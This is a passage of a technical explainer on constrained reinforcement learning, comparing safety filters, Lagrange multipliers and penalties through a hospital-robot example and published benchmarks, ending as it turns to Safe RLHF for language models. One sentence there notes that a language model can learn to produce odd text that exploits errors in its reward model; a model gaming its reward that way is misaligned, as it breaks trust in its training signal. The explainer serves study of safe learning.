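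Without a model of the kernel, a filter can check a backup plan instead. It simulates the proposed action followed by full braking, and allows the action only if the robot would stop in time. This needs less computation in advance, but the filter may reject actions that are safe for some reason other than braking.

The guarantee covers every trip from the first step of training, however bad the policy is. It holds only if the robot starts in a safe state, its sensors measure that state correctly, and the model predicts the result of each action, or at least a range that includes it. On a wet floor, a robot at speed 3 with 3 metres left might fail to slow down on its first attempt and hit the door, even though the filter approved every action. Engineers can allow for this with a larger margin, but that makes the robot slower on dry floors too.

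Filters are also poorly suited to average budgets. A filter that allows no risk of a collision keeps the robot out of the corridor, while one that allows a 5% risk lets it in on every trip. To use the corridor on 40% of trips, the robot needs another mechanism to decide when to go. A hospital could reasonably use a multiplier to limit light bumps and a filter to block anything that could injure someone.

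Some filters use learned estimates in place of a model. In one algorithm by Jiang and colleagues, the agent considers only actions for which the cost so far plus the estimated future cost is within the allowance. To be cautious, it learns two estimates of future cost and uses the higher one. But both estimates can be badly wrong early in training, so this method lacks the main advantage of a filter. Achiam and colleagues describe an earlier driving system in which a learned network chose only what the car should try to do, while a planner that did not learn chose the path and enforced the safety constraints.

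### Training with a filter in place

A filter that operates during training can leave the policy itself unsafe. Suppose the robot proposes the corridor on every pharmacy trip, and the filter redirects it to the detour before it enters. Each trip scores −20, the same as if the robot had chosen the detour, so training doesn't teach it to stop proposing the corridor. If an engineer later switches the filter off, the robot has a collision on one trip in 20. A Lagrange multiplier doesn't help, because the filter prevents every collision, so the measured cost stays at zero.

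The designer can fix this by subtracting points for each correction. The filter has already made the faster route unavailable, so the penalty only has to break a tie. Even 1 point is enough here, because proposing the corridor then scores −21 and choosing the detour scores −20. Without the filter, the penalty for a collision had to be above 200 to have the same effect.

A large penalty on corrections can still do harm. Suppose sensor noise causes an average of four corrections per trip near the pharmacy hatch, and the policy can't predict them. With a penalty of 1 point per correction, the trip scores −24. With a penalty of 50 points, it scores −220, while staying at the dock until the time limit scores −200, so the robot learns to stay there because of false alarms. Tracking corrections as a separate cost would at least let the designer see how often they happen and set a limit that allows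 for noise.

What the learning algorithm learns from a correction also depends on which action it records. If it records the proposed action with the result of the safe one, it learns that the unsafe action has good results, which is true only while the filter is on. If it records the action that the robot carried out, it gets no data about the unsafe one, so its estimate for that action remains a guess. An engineer who plans to remove the filter after training should therefore first test the policy without it in simulation.

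### Violations during learning and after it

The mechanisms differ most in how many collisions occur while the robot is still learning. The table compares them over the first 12 rounds of training, assuming 100 pharmacy trips per round, accurate estimates and a robot that responds immediately to a new weight. The budget for these 1,200 trips is 24 collisions.

| Method | Expected collisions in training | Collisions per 100 trips afterwards | Steps per trip afterwards |
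|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier starting at 0 | 45 | 0 or 5, depending on the last round | 20 or 10 |
| Multiplier starting at 1,000 | 0 | 0 if training stops here | 20 |
| CPO starting on the detour | At most 24 | 2 once the share reaches 40% | 16 |
| Filter that blocks the corridor | 0 | 0 | 20 |

PCPO doesn't always have fewer cumulative violations than methods with a multiplier. In these 12 rounds, a method whose multiplier starts at 1,000 has no collisions, and no method can have fewer. This contradicts Yang and colleagues' claim that PCPO has fewer violations whatever the starting policy and the number of updates.

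Published measures can also leave out the worst part of training. Belouadah and colleagues report how often each algorithm exceeded its limit during training, but they start counting only after the first 30% of the training budget. This is a fair way to compare how steady the algorithms are later on, but a hospital couldn't use it to estimate how many people a robot might hit in its first week.

Whether early violations matter depends on where the robot trains. In a simulator, 45 collisions harm nobody, so the hospital can choose whichever method produces the best final policy. But the simulator has to represent people accurately, much as a filter's model does. If the robot learns among patients, the hospital needs a filter or a safe starting policy with small updates.

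Once training stops, a policy can't adapt to a change in the hospital. If the corridor gets busier and the collision risk there rises from 5% to 10%, a robot that uses it on 40% of trips will average 0.04 collisions per trip, twice its budget. A multiplier that keeps adjusting would eventually reduce the share to 20%, but only after more people had been hit. A filter that blocks the corridor would be unaffected, but one that lets the robot in and predicts where people will walk could still fail if a child runs out of a side room.

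## One constraint across many goals

A robot with a goal-conditioned policy uses the same network for every destination, so the designer has to decide whether to limit collisions for each destination separately or only on average over all of them. The choice affects who gets hit, because an average limit allows more collisions on the way to some destinations if there are fewer on the way to others. If the limit is zero, the two options are equivalent, because the average can be zero only if every destination has zero collisions.

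### A budget for each goal or an average over goals

If C is the number of collisions on a trip and g is the goal, the two limits are:

for each goal: E[C | g] ≤ d, for every g
on average: the mean of E[C | g] over all trips ≤ d

Suppose the hospital robot makes equal numbers of trips to the pharmacy and the laboratory, and d is 0.02. With a budget for each destination, it uses the corridor on 40% of trips to either, as before. With an average budget, it can use its whole allowance where that saves the most time. The corridor saves ten times as many steps on laboratory trips for the same risk, so the best policy never takes it to the pharmacy. If q is the share of laboratory trips through the corridor:

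(0 + 0.05q) ÷ 2 ≤ 0.02, so q is at most 0.8

| 2% budget | Corridor use, pharmacy | Corridor use, laboratory | Collisions, pharmacy | Collisions, laboratory | Average steps per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For each destination | 40% | 40% | 2% | 2% | 43 |
| On average | 0% | 80% | 0% | 4% | 25 |

Over 2,000 trips, the hospital can expect 40 collisions under either rule. Separate budgets move half of these collisions to the pharmacy route and add 18 steps to the average trip. The average budget is clearly better if the same staff walk both corridors. But if patients use the laboratory corridor and only porters use the pharmacy corridor, the hospital may decide that fewer collisions near patients justify the extra steps.

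An average budget also depends on the mix of errands. If four trips in five later go to the laboratory, the unchanged policy in the bottom row of the table has collisions on 3.2% of all trips. Adding harmless errands can also make the others more dangerous. Suppose the hospital adds a third, equally frequent errand with no risk. The average budget now allows the robot to take the corridor on every laboratory trip and on 20% of pharmacy trips, so collisions rise to 5% of laboratory trips and 1% of pharmacy trips.

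During training, the designer chooses the mix of starts and goals, usually for reasons unrelated to safety. This choice can greatly affect learning. When Toussaint and colleagues generated starts and goals randomly, their simulated arm learned to bring a ball to the requested position in about 5% of attempts. With starts and goals that satisfied their physical constraints, and early practice that began close to the goal, it succeeded in about 93%. They did not measure unsafe behaviour. In a problem with an average budget, though, the same kind of practice could cause the Lagrange multiplier to fall to zero before the long trips begin, because short early trips offer few chances for collisions.

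Feng, Parimi and Williams (2025) argue in *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation guided by Goal-Conditioned Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a cost limit is specific to a task and that each goal is in effect a separate task, so a limit for one goal doesn't apply directly to the others. They therefore tune the limit rather than treat it as a requirement, and they warn that if it is too low, the agent concentrates on reducing costs and neglects its goals.

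### Multipliers that depend on the goal

A designer who wants to keep separate budgets can give each goal its own Lagrange multiplier. In the hospital, the pharmacy multiplier would stay around 200 and the laboratory multiplier around 2,000. A single multiplier can't replace them, because one high enough to protect people on the laboratory route would leave the pharmacy budget unused.

Separate multipliers need a lot of data. Suppose the robot serves 50 destinations and makes 100 trips between updates, two per destination. If the corridor to one destination has a 5% collision risk, about 90% of updates will include no collision there and will slightly lower that destination's weight. When a collision happens, the measured rate is 50%, and with a step size of 1,000 the weight jumps by 480.

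A network that takes the goal as an input and returns a multiplier could share information between destinations, much as the network of Yu and colleagues does for states. However, it would probably give neighbouring destinations similar multipliers even when they need very different ones. The pharmacy and the laboratory could be next door and need multipliers that differ by a factor of ten, because only one has a short detour.

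### What hindsight relabelling does to costs

When hindsight relabelling gives a recorded trip a new goal, the collisions stay at the same steps. The trip's collision total may still change, because the new goal can end the trip at a different step. Suppose the robot sets off for the laboratory, passes a linen cupboard at step 4, hits someone at step 6, passes the blood bank at step 8 and arrives at step 10.

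| Goal after relabelling | Steps to arrive | Collisions before arrival | Collisions in the whole recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linen cupboard | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Blood bank | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Laboratory (original) | 10 | 1 | 1 |

If the hospital requires safety only until the robot arrives, zero is the correct cost for the relabelled trip to the cupboard. If the robot must also stay safe afterwards, the designer can't simply cut the recording off at the new goal.

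Some costs depend on the goal. If a robot may not stop in front of any hatch except the one it is delivering to, the cost of the same step can change with the goal, so the algorithm must recompute the cost along with the reward whenever the goal changes. Many researchers avoid this problem by leaving the goal out of the cost function. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses a cost that depends only on the state.

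Even then, the expected total cost depends on the goal, because the goal determines the route. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) explains that relabelled attempts are off-policy, meaning that the current policy would generally have acted differently if given the new goal from the start. The relabelled trip to the blood bank has one collision, but we can't infer from it how often the robot hits people when someone actually sends it there. An algorithm can still learn from each recorded step, since the step's cost and the state that followed are real, but it should update its multipliers only from trips with their original goals.

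Relabelling can also present an unsafe path as a success. *GCHR* (2025) notes that relabelled steps always earn a positive reward, because the new goal is a place the robot went on to reach. Suppose a collision stops the robot until someone inspects it. If the algorithm then takes the final position as the goal, it records a successful trip to the spot where the robot hit a person. Every recording that reaches the end of the corridor is free of collisions, because a collision would have stopped the robot before it got there. An algorithm that learns only from these recordings would treat the corridor as safe.

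The choice of which recordings to reuse has a similar effect. *Replay For Safety* (2021) points out that this choice changes the rewards and next states the learner sees, and proposes using this effect deliberately. If 5 corridor trips in 100 had a collision and the algorithm replays those four times as often as the others, the risk appears to be about 17%, and the robot becomes more cautious. The choice can also make the risk look smaller. Quessy and colleagues delete recent low-scoring attempts to stop their agent from giving up, which could remove evidence of danger if those attempts include the violations.

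### Learning from recordings with a recovery policy

A robot that learns only from recordings can't hurt anyone in training, but it depends entirely on the designer's labels. In *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Tasks with Recovery Policy*, Cao, Yan and colleagues (2024) train two policies from recordings. One heads for the goal, and the other, the recovery policy, tries to lower the expected cost while still making progress. A network estimates the future cost for the current state, action and goal, and the recovery policy takes over whenever the estimate exceeds the limit. Their formal problem has one limit and one multiplier for all goals, but the check during use is closer to a separate budget for each goal because it applies that limit to the trip in progress.

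Their relabelling rule excludes attempts that end inside the unsafe area but, as written, doesn't check earlier states, so a path that crosses the unsafe area and comes out the other side counts as a success. The goal-seeking policy learns largely by copying recorded actions, with more weight on those that reach the relabelled goal quickly. With γ at 0.99, the speed factor in this weight is 0.90 at the start of a 10-step corridor trip and 0.82 at the start of a 20-step detour, whether or not anyone was hit. The method relies on the recovery policy to correct the result.

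To train the recovery policy, Cao and colleagues keep only successful attempts that included some violation, and they zero the cost of the last unsafe step before each return to safety. This encourages the robot to leave the unsafe area. The same rule would be bad for the hospital, where a collision lasts one step, because it would erase the cost of every collision.

They tested the method on a simulated arm that had to reach a goal, or lift, push or slide an object to one, with an obstacle in a random position. The cost was 1 for every step on which the gripper or object came too close to the obstacle, and the limit was 1.5 per attempt. The recordings came from a trained expert, random actions or a mixture of both. Averaged over 14 combinations of task and data, the method succeeded in 73% of attempts at a cost of 1.2. Both GoFAR, which pursues goals without constraints, and a method with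 an adjustable Lagrange multiplier succeeded in about 65% of attempts, at a cost above 4.

This average has the same weakness as an average budget. In 5 of the 14 combinations, the new method exceeded the limit, by as much as 1.0. All five used recordings that were at least 80% random, so the method was least safe where it had the fewest good examples. (The paper also gives two formulas for the expected cost that don't agree. Under one of them the estimate can never exceed 1, so the recovery policy would never take over at a limit of 1.5.)

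In a separate simulation of a pushing task, the constrained method succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 78% for a goal-reaching method without constraints. Its cost was 0.98 rather than 1.49, though even the unconstrained method was within the limit of 1.5. Cao and colleagues then ran the policy on a real arm without further training, and it pushed an object around an obstacle. The policy can therefore work outside the simulator, but one successful run is little evidence of how often it fails.

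### A safety policy that ignores the goal

The robot has to brake for a person in the corridor whether it is carrying medicines to the pharmacy or blood to the laboratory, so the safety constraint doesn't depend on the goal. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, use this to protect an agent while it learns. They first train a safety policy, which doesn't take a goal as an input, in a simulator where failures are harmless. They then freeze it and train a goal-conditioned policy with hindsight relabelling. Before each action, the system estimates how many steps the safety policy would need to bring the agent back to a stable state, averaged over the worst 10% of cases. If the estimate is too high, or if the agent gets too close to failure, the safety policy takes control.

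They tested this on a cart that balances a pole while moving to a requested position, and on a simulated drone that flies to requested points. Mistakes included letting the pole tip too far and leaving the permitted space. Neither machine can avoid danger by doing nothing. The agent made 27 mistakes in 500,000 steps in the worst of 12 runs with the cart, and 7 in a million steps in the worst of 9 runs with the drone. No attempt lasted more than 500 steps, so mistakes occurred in at most 2.7% and 0.35% of attempts in those two runs. Some runs had no mistakes. These counts exclude pretraining, which took at least 2 million steps.

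The cart reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for an agent trained with relabelling but no protection. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues explain that some goals were close to the ends of the track, so the safety policy kept the cart away from them. The protected drone reached almost as many goals as the unprotected one, but its results varied more between runs.

The switching thresholds also mattered. When the safety policy took over at an estimate of 30 steps and gave back control below 30, the cart made no mistakes in any run but reached few goals. With both thresholds at 70, it reached more goals but made far more mistakes. The best compromise was to take over at 70 and give back control below 30. For the drone, a gap between the thresholds made the results worse, so a designer can't assume that settings that work for one machine will work for another.

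With those compromise settings, all of the cart's mistakes happened after the safety policy had taken control, so the system had detected the danger too late. Before a typical failure, the networks that estimated the risk gave very different estimates, which suggests that the safety policy had little training in such states. Results also varied greatly with the pretraining run. One safety policy led to no mistakes in three runs with the cart, while another led to more than 25 in a single run.

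### Goals that are far apart

An agent has more chances to incur costs on a long trip, and goal-conditioned policies tend to be worse at reaching distant goals. Feng and colleagues therefore split long trips into short ones. Their agent first learns, without any constraint, to predict the distance and the cost between pairs of places. It then builds a map from places stored in its memory, removes connections it predicts are too long or too costly, and plans a route through the rest. A policy trained with a Lagrange multiplier moves the agent from one waypoint to the next.

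The cut-off applies to each connection, not the whole route. If the hospital removed every connection with more than 0.02 expected collisions, a route with five connections could still have a total of 0.1. A planner that added up the expected collisions along the route could enforce a limit for the whole trip, if the predictions were accurate.

Feng and colleagues tested their method on a flat map with an obstacle and in four simulated indoor scenes that the agent saw only through images. The cost rose as an agent approached an obstacle, so it measured closeness rather than collisions. On the hardest single-agent trips through the indoor scenes, an unconstrained policy had an average cost of 13.4 to 16.4, depending on the scene. The range was 8.6 to 11.6 for a constrained policy and 6.5 to 10.9 when the constrained policy also followed a planned route. Success rates stayed at 96% or higher.

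On easy trips, the constrained policy on its own had almost the same cost as the unconstrained one in three of the four scenes. On the hardest trips across the flat map, its cost was slightly higher, at 4.2 compared with 4.0. Feng and colleagues used a cost limit of 10 throughout, and the costs of all these trips were well below it, so they probably did not push the multiplier up. A single limit for every goal can therefore restrict the policy on long trips but have no effect on short ones, even when a short trip could easily be safer.

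Planning around costs helped more when several agents shared the space. With ten agents on the hardest trips in one scene, a planner that ignored costs had an average cost of 27.4 and succeeded 62% of the time. The new method had an average cost of 13.9 and succeeded 92% of the time.

### Goals and layouts that training did not include

Suppose the hospital opens a blood bank that the robot has never visited. The viability kernel depends on how the robot moves and where the obstacles and people are, but not on the destination. A filter that correctly keeps the robot inside the kernel on pharmacy trips will therefore also do so on trips to the blood bank. A learned safety policy has the same advantage only in states it has practised, and a new goal can easily lead the robot into unfamiliar states.

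An average budget doesn't carry over to new destinations in this way. Even if the robot has collisions on exactly 2% of trips to each old destination, the route to the blood bank may lead through the emergency department. The policy network will produce some route there, but nothing in its training limits that route's risk, so the hospital would have to test it. A robot with a 2% collision risk would complete 150 trips without a collision only about 5% of the time, so 150 clean trips are reasonable evidence that the new destination is within budget. Testing 50 destinations this way takes 7,500 trips, because 150 trips spread over all of them would test only the average risk.

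In the experiments with the arm, the cart, the drone and the indoor scenes, the test goals came from the same surroundings as the training goals. The results therefore show only that a policy can handle new combinations of familiar starts and destinations, not how it would behave in a new building.

When the dangers change, a policy can become unsafe even on the way to a familiar goal. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) try to reduce the learning that such changes require. A successor representation predicts how often the agent will visit each state, counting later visits for less. Multiplying each prediction by the cost of that state and adding up the results gives the expected cost. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the robot spends four steps of its corridor trip outside the X-ray room, where each step carries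 an average of 0.0125 collisions. The trip's expected cost is 4 × 0.0125, or 0.05. If the crowd moves to the lifts, where the robot spends only two steps, the estimate falls to 0.025 without any new learning about how the robot moves.

Girstl and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze of one to three rooms, with a single goal and a limit of five steps in costly cells. In one room, their method reached the goal within the limit on about 70% of attempts late in training, while the best existing methods did so on over 80%. Only their method exceeded 60% in two rooms and 30% in three. The comparison favours their method because they tuned it for the maze but ran most of the others with default settings. Its success rate in three rooms was just above 30%, so most attempts there still failed or exceeded the limit.

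They then changed the layout of the costly cells. When they replaced a diamond with a large square, the agent found a way around it after they retrained little more than the part that predicts costs. In a harder test, they swapped the permitted and forbidden areas almost completely, and the agent still found a feasible route. Their main evidence is a set of drawings of the agent's paths, which show that it can find a safe route but not how reliably it does so. The agent also has to learn where the new costs are, so the robot must either be told about the wet floor or drive across it to find out.

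An agent that has obeyed its old constraint has the least experience of the places it was forbidden to enter, and the new safe route may run through them. Girstl and colleagues reduced this problem by first training part of the network on random observations from the whole maze. Without this step, retraining the full system sometimes made the agent perform worse.

*AnySafe* (2025) applies hindsight relabelling to the constraint instead of the goal. Its safety filter takes the constraint as an input, and training treats states from past recordings as if they had been forbidden. In the hospital, a recording of an ordinary drive past the X-ray room could train the filter to avoid that spot if a cleaner later mops the floor there. The designer doesn't have to foresee the wet floor, but someone still has to specify it as a constraint.

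## Evidence from simulated and physical control

The main benchmarks compare constrained methods with one another and with an agent that ignores safety. These comparisons can show that constraints reduce unsafe behaviour, but not that a well-chosen fixed penalty would have done worse. To test that, researchers could train many robots with a limit and many with a fixed penalty, tune both methods with equal care and count the collisions.

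### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated robot tasks for testing constrained learning. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes the tasks and the first results. A robot has to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box to a target. The robot is a simple point that turns and drives, a car with two driven wheels, or a four-legged machine called Doggo. Each combination of robot and task has one version with some dangers and another with many, which makes 18 environments. The dangers include forbidden areas on the floor, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects, and their positions change in every episode. Each step with an unsafe event adds a cost of 1, and the limit on the average total cost is 25 per episode of 1,000 steps.

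Ray and colleagues trained two ordinary algorithms that ignored the cost, PPO and its forerunner TRPO. They also trained versions of both with a Lagrange multiplier, as well as CPO, which restricts each policy update. They tuned each type of algorithm by hand and ran every experiment three times with different random seeds. The table gives averages over all 18 tasks, as multiples of the result for ordinary PPO.

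| Method | Return | Cost above the limit | Average cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The multiplier removed at least 97% of the excess cost, but the agents lost between two thirds and three quarters of their return. CPO kept most of the return but removed only about 40% of the excess cost. This contradicted the 2017 paper that introduced CPO, which Achiam also co-wrote. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors and infer that the new tasks were harder. They also left out the learned failure predictor that had given the original CPO a safety margin, so the comparison is a little unfair to CPO.

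The averages include some agents that were safe mainly because they achieved nothing. With a multiplier, Doggo earned at most 5% of PPO's return, although it learned to walk well when it could ignore the cost. The point robot, trained using TRPO with a multiplier, earned 57% of PPO's return, which was 39% of what TRPO earned without a multiplier.

### Were the penalties fixed?

Massiani and colleagues cite this benchmark in support of penalties, writing that penalty methods found useful policies within the limits and outperformed constrained algorithms such as CPO. However, none of the benchmark's agents had a fixed penalty, so it is not good evidence for fixed penalties. Ray and colleagues describe the weights as "adaptive penalty coefficients", and training raised or lowered each one until the agent met the limit of 25. CPO also calculates a weight, from scratch at every update. The benchmark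 therefore compares two ways of enforcing a limit.

A multiplier may often settle near a value that the designer could have used as a fixed penalty from the start, but the designer would first have to run the adaptive method to find that value. The theorem of Massiani and colleagues doesn't help here, because it covers only a budget of zero.

Ray and colleagues argue against fixed penalties on much the same grounds as Ramirez and colleagues, but they cite three earlier studies, including the CPO paper, rather than testing the claim in an experiment of their own. Safety Gym is therefore good evidence that a multiplier can enforce a limit, but it adds no new evidence to the dispute about fixed penalties.

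### Safety-Gymnasium and GUARD

In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) updated and extended the tasks and wrote new versions of 16 algorithms. Their main comparison covers eight constrained algorithms and ordinary PPO on 26 tasks. In six, a robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. The other 20 are navigation tasks like those in Safety Gym.

On the running tasks, adding a multiplier to PPO reduced the cost, which measures unsafe behaviour, by 98% and the return by 45%. On the navigation tasks, ordinary PPO averaged nearly eight times the cost limit. Adding the multiplier reduced the cost on these tasks by about 89% and the return by about 64%, based on averages of the published figures.

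But many of the constrained agents broke their limits. The eight algorithms exceeded the limit in 87 of 160 navigation results. PPO with a multiplier did so least often, on 6 of the 20 tasks. Ji and colleagues write that every constrained algorithm stayed within the limit on the running tasks, but four of the 48 results in their table exceed it, one at 2.38 times the limit.

Results also differed between software versions. On one of the easier goal-reaching tasks, PPO with a multiplier had a cost of 1.5 times the limit in the new version and 0.77 times in OpenAI's version. The algorithm and the limit were nominally the same, so a method could pass or fail depending on whose code the tester used. Ji and colleagues report at least three seeds for this comparison, which is too few to rule out chance.

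Some of the baselines also look weak. On one pushing task, an algorithm with a multiplier achieved 5.3 times the return of ordinary PPO. A constraint can only rule policies out, so the best constrained policy can't have a higher return than the best unconstrained one. PPO must therefore have been far from its best on this task, and we can't use the comparison to measure how much return the safety constraint takes away.

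Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, tried to make comparisons fairer by building seven safe methods on the same algorithm, TRPO, with neural networks of the same size. They tuned each method's own settings and set the target cost to zero. Their 72 test suites include robot arms, a drone and a humanoid, and some have "ghosts", dangers that move towards the robot.

CPO, its 2020 variant and the methods with multipliers all had difficulty reaching zero violations. In a closer look at four of the suites, Lagrangian methods were the safest. CPO and its variant earned nearly as much as unconstrained TRPO but were less safe, particularly with complicated robots. This agrees with Ray and colleagues' results. The ranking was not the same for every robot, however. On robot arms, Lagrangian methods struggled to learn the task, while methods that correct each action with a learned model of the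 cost did well on both reward and safety. Those correcting methods failed on a four-legged robot, where the cost was harder to predict. (Zhao and colleagues also contradict themselves about them, ranking them best at reducing cost in one passage and worst in another.)

The method in GUARD closest to a fixed penalty uses a barrier term that grows as the unused budget shrinks, with a strength the designer sets in advance. Zhao and colleagues group it with the Lagrangian methods, and it did worst among them on both reward and safety. This is weak evidence against penalties, because the formula takes the logarithm of the unused budget. With a target of zero, the unused budget is never positive, so the formula as written is undefined.

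### When researchers set the limit to zero

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) reran ten earlier constrained methods with a limit of zero on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five seeds and 20 million steps per run. The comparison is not independent, because they were testing their own new method and kept the default settings for the others. It is still useful because they report the share of episodes without a single violation, which an average cost does not show. The table gives some of the results for the point robot, which had to reach goals on the most crowded map.

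| Method | Return | Average cost per episode | Episodes with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO (new) | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| PPO with a multiplier | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.1 | 17 | 79% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% |

Even the safest method here had a violation in 12% of episodes. Its average cost was 8.7, so those episodes must have averaged about 70 each. As with the imaginary route through the loading bay, most trips had no violation and a few were very bad.

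CPO's result is almost the reverse of its result in Safety Gym, where it earned high reward but broke its limit. With a limit of zero, CPO can rarely find a nearby policy within the limit, so it spends much of its time only reducing the cost. Wagner and colleagues measured the direction of each update on another task and found that most of CPO's updates either did nothing to raise the reward or worked against it. Multipliers have a different problem: because cost is never below zero, they can never fall, so a weight that starts too high stays too high. The ranking of these algorithms therefore depends on the limit.

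SB-TRPO avoids both problems by requiring each update to achieve only a fixed fraction, here 75%, of the largest reduction in cost possible with a small change to the policy. The rest of the update can go towards increasing the reward. The method earned a positive return on all seven tasks, but on the four hardest, 21% to 34% of episodes had violations. Wagner and colleagues recommend combining it with safeguards during deployment, such as a filter.

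They also tried a limit of 15 for the older methods. On the easier tasks, the agents used up the allowance and became less safe without earning much more reward. On the harder tasks, they earned modestly more reward and were clearly less safe. This supports a limit of zero for dangers that an agent can learn to avoid completely. It does not apply to the hospital's corridor, where some risk remains whatever the robot does.

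### A direct test of penalties against limits

Marchesini and colleagues trained a small simulated robot to reach targets without a map, using 11 laser readings of the distance to nearby obstacles. In the main tests, the robot could drive through obstacles at a cost, which gave it an incentive to take unsafe short cuts. They compared ordinary PPO, PPO with a fixed penalty for collisions, and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, with ten runs of each. They set the cost limit for the multiplier version to the average cost that the penalised agent had reached, a sensible way to give both methods a similar target.

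They also tested their own penalty for dangerous choices, based on hand-written rules such as not driving forward when an obstacle is close ahead. The collision penalty is the fairer comparison for the multiplier, because both methods learn only from collisions. The table shows how the best policy from each run performed on a larger map that was not used in training. The last column is the average cost divided by the average number of goals.

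| Method | Goals reached | Cost | Cost per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no safety signal | 10.0 | 52.0 | 5.2 |
| Fixed penalty for collisions | 6.4 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Fixed penalty for dangerous choices | 7.7 | 17.9 | 2.3 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 2.5 | 18.2 | 7.3 |

In the same number of hours, the robot trained with the multiplier had fewer collisions than the one trained with the collision penalty, but it reached fewer than half as many goals. For the same number of deliveries, it had more collisions than the penalty-trained robot, and more even than a robot that ignores safety. Most hospitals need a set number of deliveries, so this result favours penalties.

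However, this evidence comes from a single constrained algorithm, which never learned to navigate well among moving obstacles even during training. An algorithm with a damped multiplier might have done better. Marchesini and colleagues also used formal verification to calculate the share of a given set of situations in which a policy would choose a forbidden action. Lower scores are safer. With moving obstacles, the constrained policies scored 0.37 and those with the collision penalty scored 0.44. With fixed obstacles, both scored 1.21. In a separate test with a simulated drone, the constrained agent struggled to stay within its limit and did worse than the penalised ones.

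The robot had only one kind of cost, which is the easiest case for a penalty. In Roy and colleagues' video-game experiments, fixed weights also worked well with one requirement, but good weights were hard to find with three. Together, these results suggest that the number of requirements matters more than whether a designer calls the method a penalty or a constraint.

### Unsafe steps during training

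*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that many benchmarks measure only the return and cost of the final policy. Ray and colleagues also averaged the cost over all of training. By that measure, agents with a multiplier had about a quarter as many unsafe steps as ordinary PPO.

A limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 still allows 250,000 of them in a training run of 10 million steps, which is how long Ray and colleagues trained the point and the car. A run could therefore comply with the limit throughout and still be unacceptable in a real hospital. Ray and colleagues add that standard algorithms that do not store and reuse old experience must keep causing unsafe events to learn about them. Wagner and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting.

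An average over training also hides how much the cost swings. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a run with large swings can have the same average as a steady one. Ji and colleagues found that the cost swung more under methods with an ordinary multiplier than under CPO, and was far above or far below the limit for more of training. PID control reduced the time far above the limit.

### From simulated costs to physical machines

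A simulated cost counts whatever the program marks as unsafe. In Safety Gym, some hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive across, and each step inside one adds 1 to the cost, regardless of the robot's speed. Reducing this cost by 98% would not necessarily reduce injuries by 98%, because a few fast collisions can do more harm than many slow ones. Ji and colleagues warn that their results may not transfer well to complex real applications, and that they have not fully covered the constraints that matter when people and machines work together.

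Some policies trained with safety limits have run on physical robots. Marchesini and colleagues ran theirs on a Turtlebot3, a small wheeled robot, and present the result as a video rather than as collision counts. Ishihara and colleagues' six-legged robot stood up, and Cao and colleagues' arm pushed an object around an obstacle. Massiani and colleagues point out that controllers trained with penalties for failure also often work well and frequently run on real systems. These cases show that both approaches are practical, but not how much harm either one prevented. Measuring that would require a second machine trained differently and enough trials of both.

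About 60 clean trips in a row would be good evidence that the hospital's constrained robot is safer than one that always takes the corridor, but not that it is safer than one with a well-chosen penalty.

The same comparison is necessary for a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, and for an industrial controller that cools a data centre. If the temperature stays within its limit after engineers install a constrained controller, this is evidence of a benefit only if the old controller, or one trained with a penalty, would have let it exceed the limit.

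Safety Gym rearranges its obstacles in every episode, but the test layouts come from the same range as the training layouts, so the benchmark does not test how agents behave in unfamiliar surroundings. Ray and colleagues expect a learned rule such as "do not strike a human" to transfer between jobs more easily than a reward for assembling a particular product. They also warn that an agent may forget how to obey its constraint while learning a new task. They propose an experiment in which the task changes but the safety requirement stays the same, as happens when a hospital gives its robot a new errand.

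## Evidence from language models trained under constraints

A similar conflict arises when engineers use reinforcement learning to train language models. A model should answer people's questions, but some answers could help someone commit a crime. Researchers can subtract points for harmful answers or set a limit on harm, as the hospital can for collisions. Harmful text is harder to detect than a collision, so researchers measure harm with a second model trained to imitate people's judgements. Much of the evidence depends on how accurate that second model is.

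### From routes to answers

The user's prompt corresponds to the goal. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each token is an action and the finished answer is like a trip. Helpfulness is the reward and harmfulness is the cost. The comparison fails when the request itself is harmful. The pharmacy is a safe destination even if the corridor is unsafe, but if a user asks how to launder money, a more complete answer does more harm, and the only safe option is to refuse.

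The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model then learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. The language model then learns to write answers with high scores. Engineers also subtract β times the KL divergence between the new model and the original one from the score, which makes the new model less likely to produce odd text that exploits errors in the reward model.

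If people give only one overall preference, each of them has to decide how much harm to accept in exchange for helpfulness. The reward model then learns a mixture of their decisions, without anyone having stated a limit on harm.

### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

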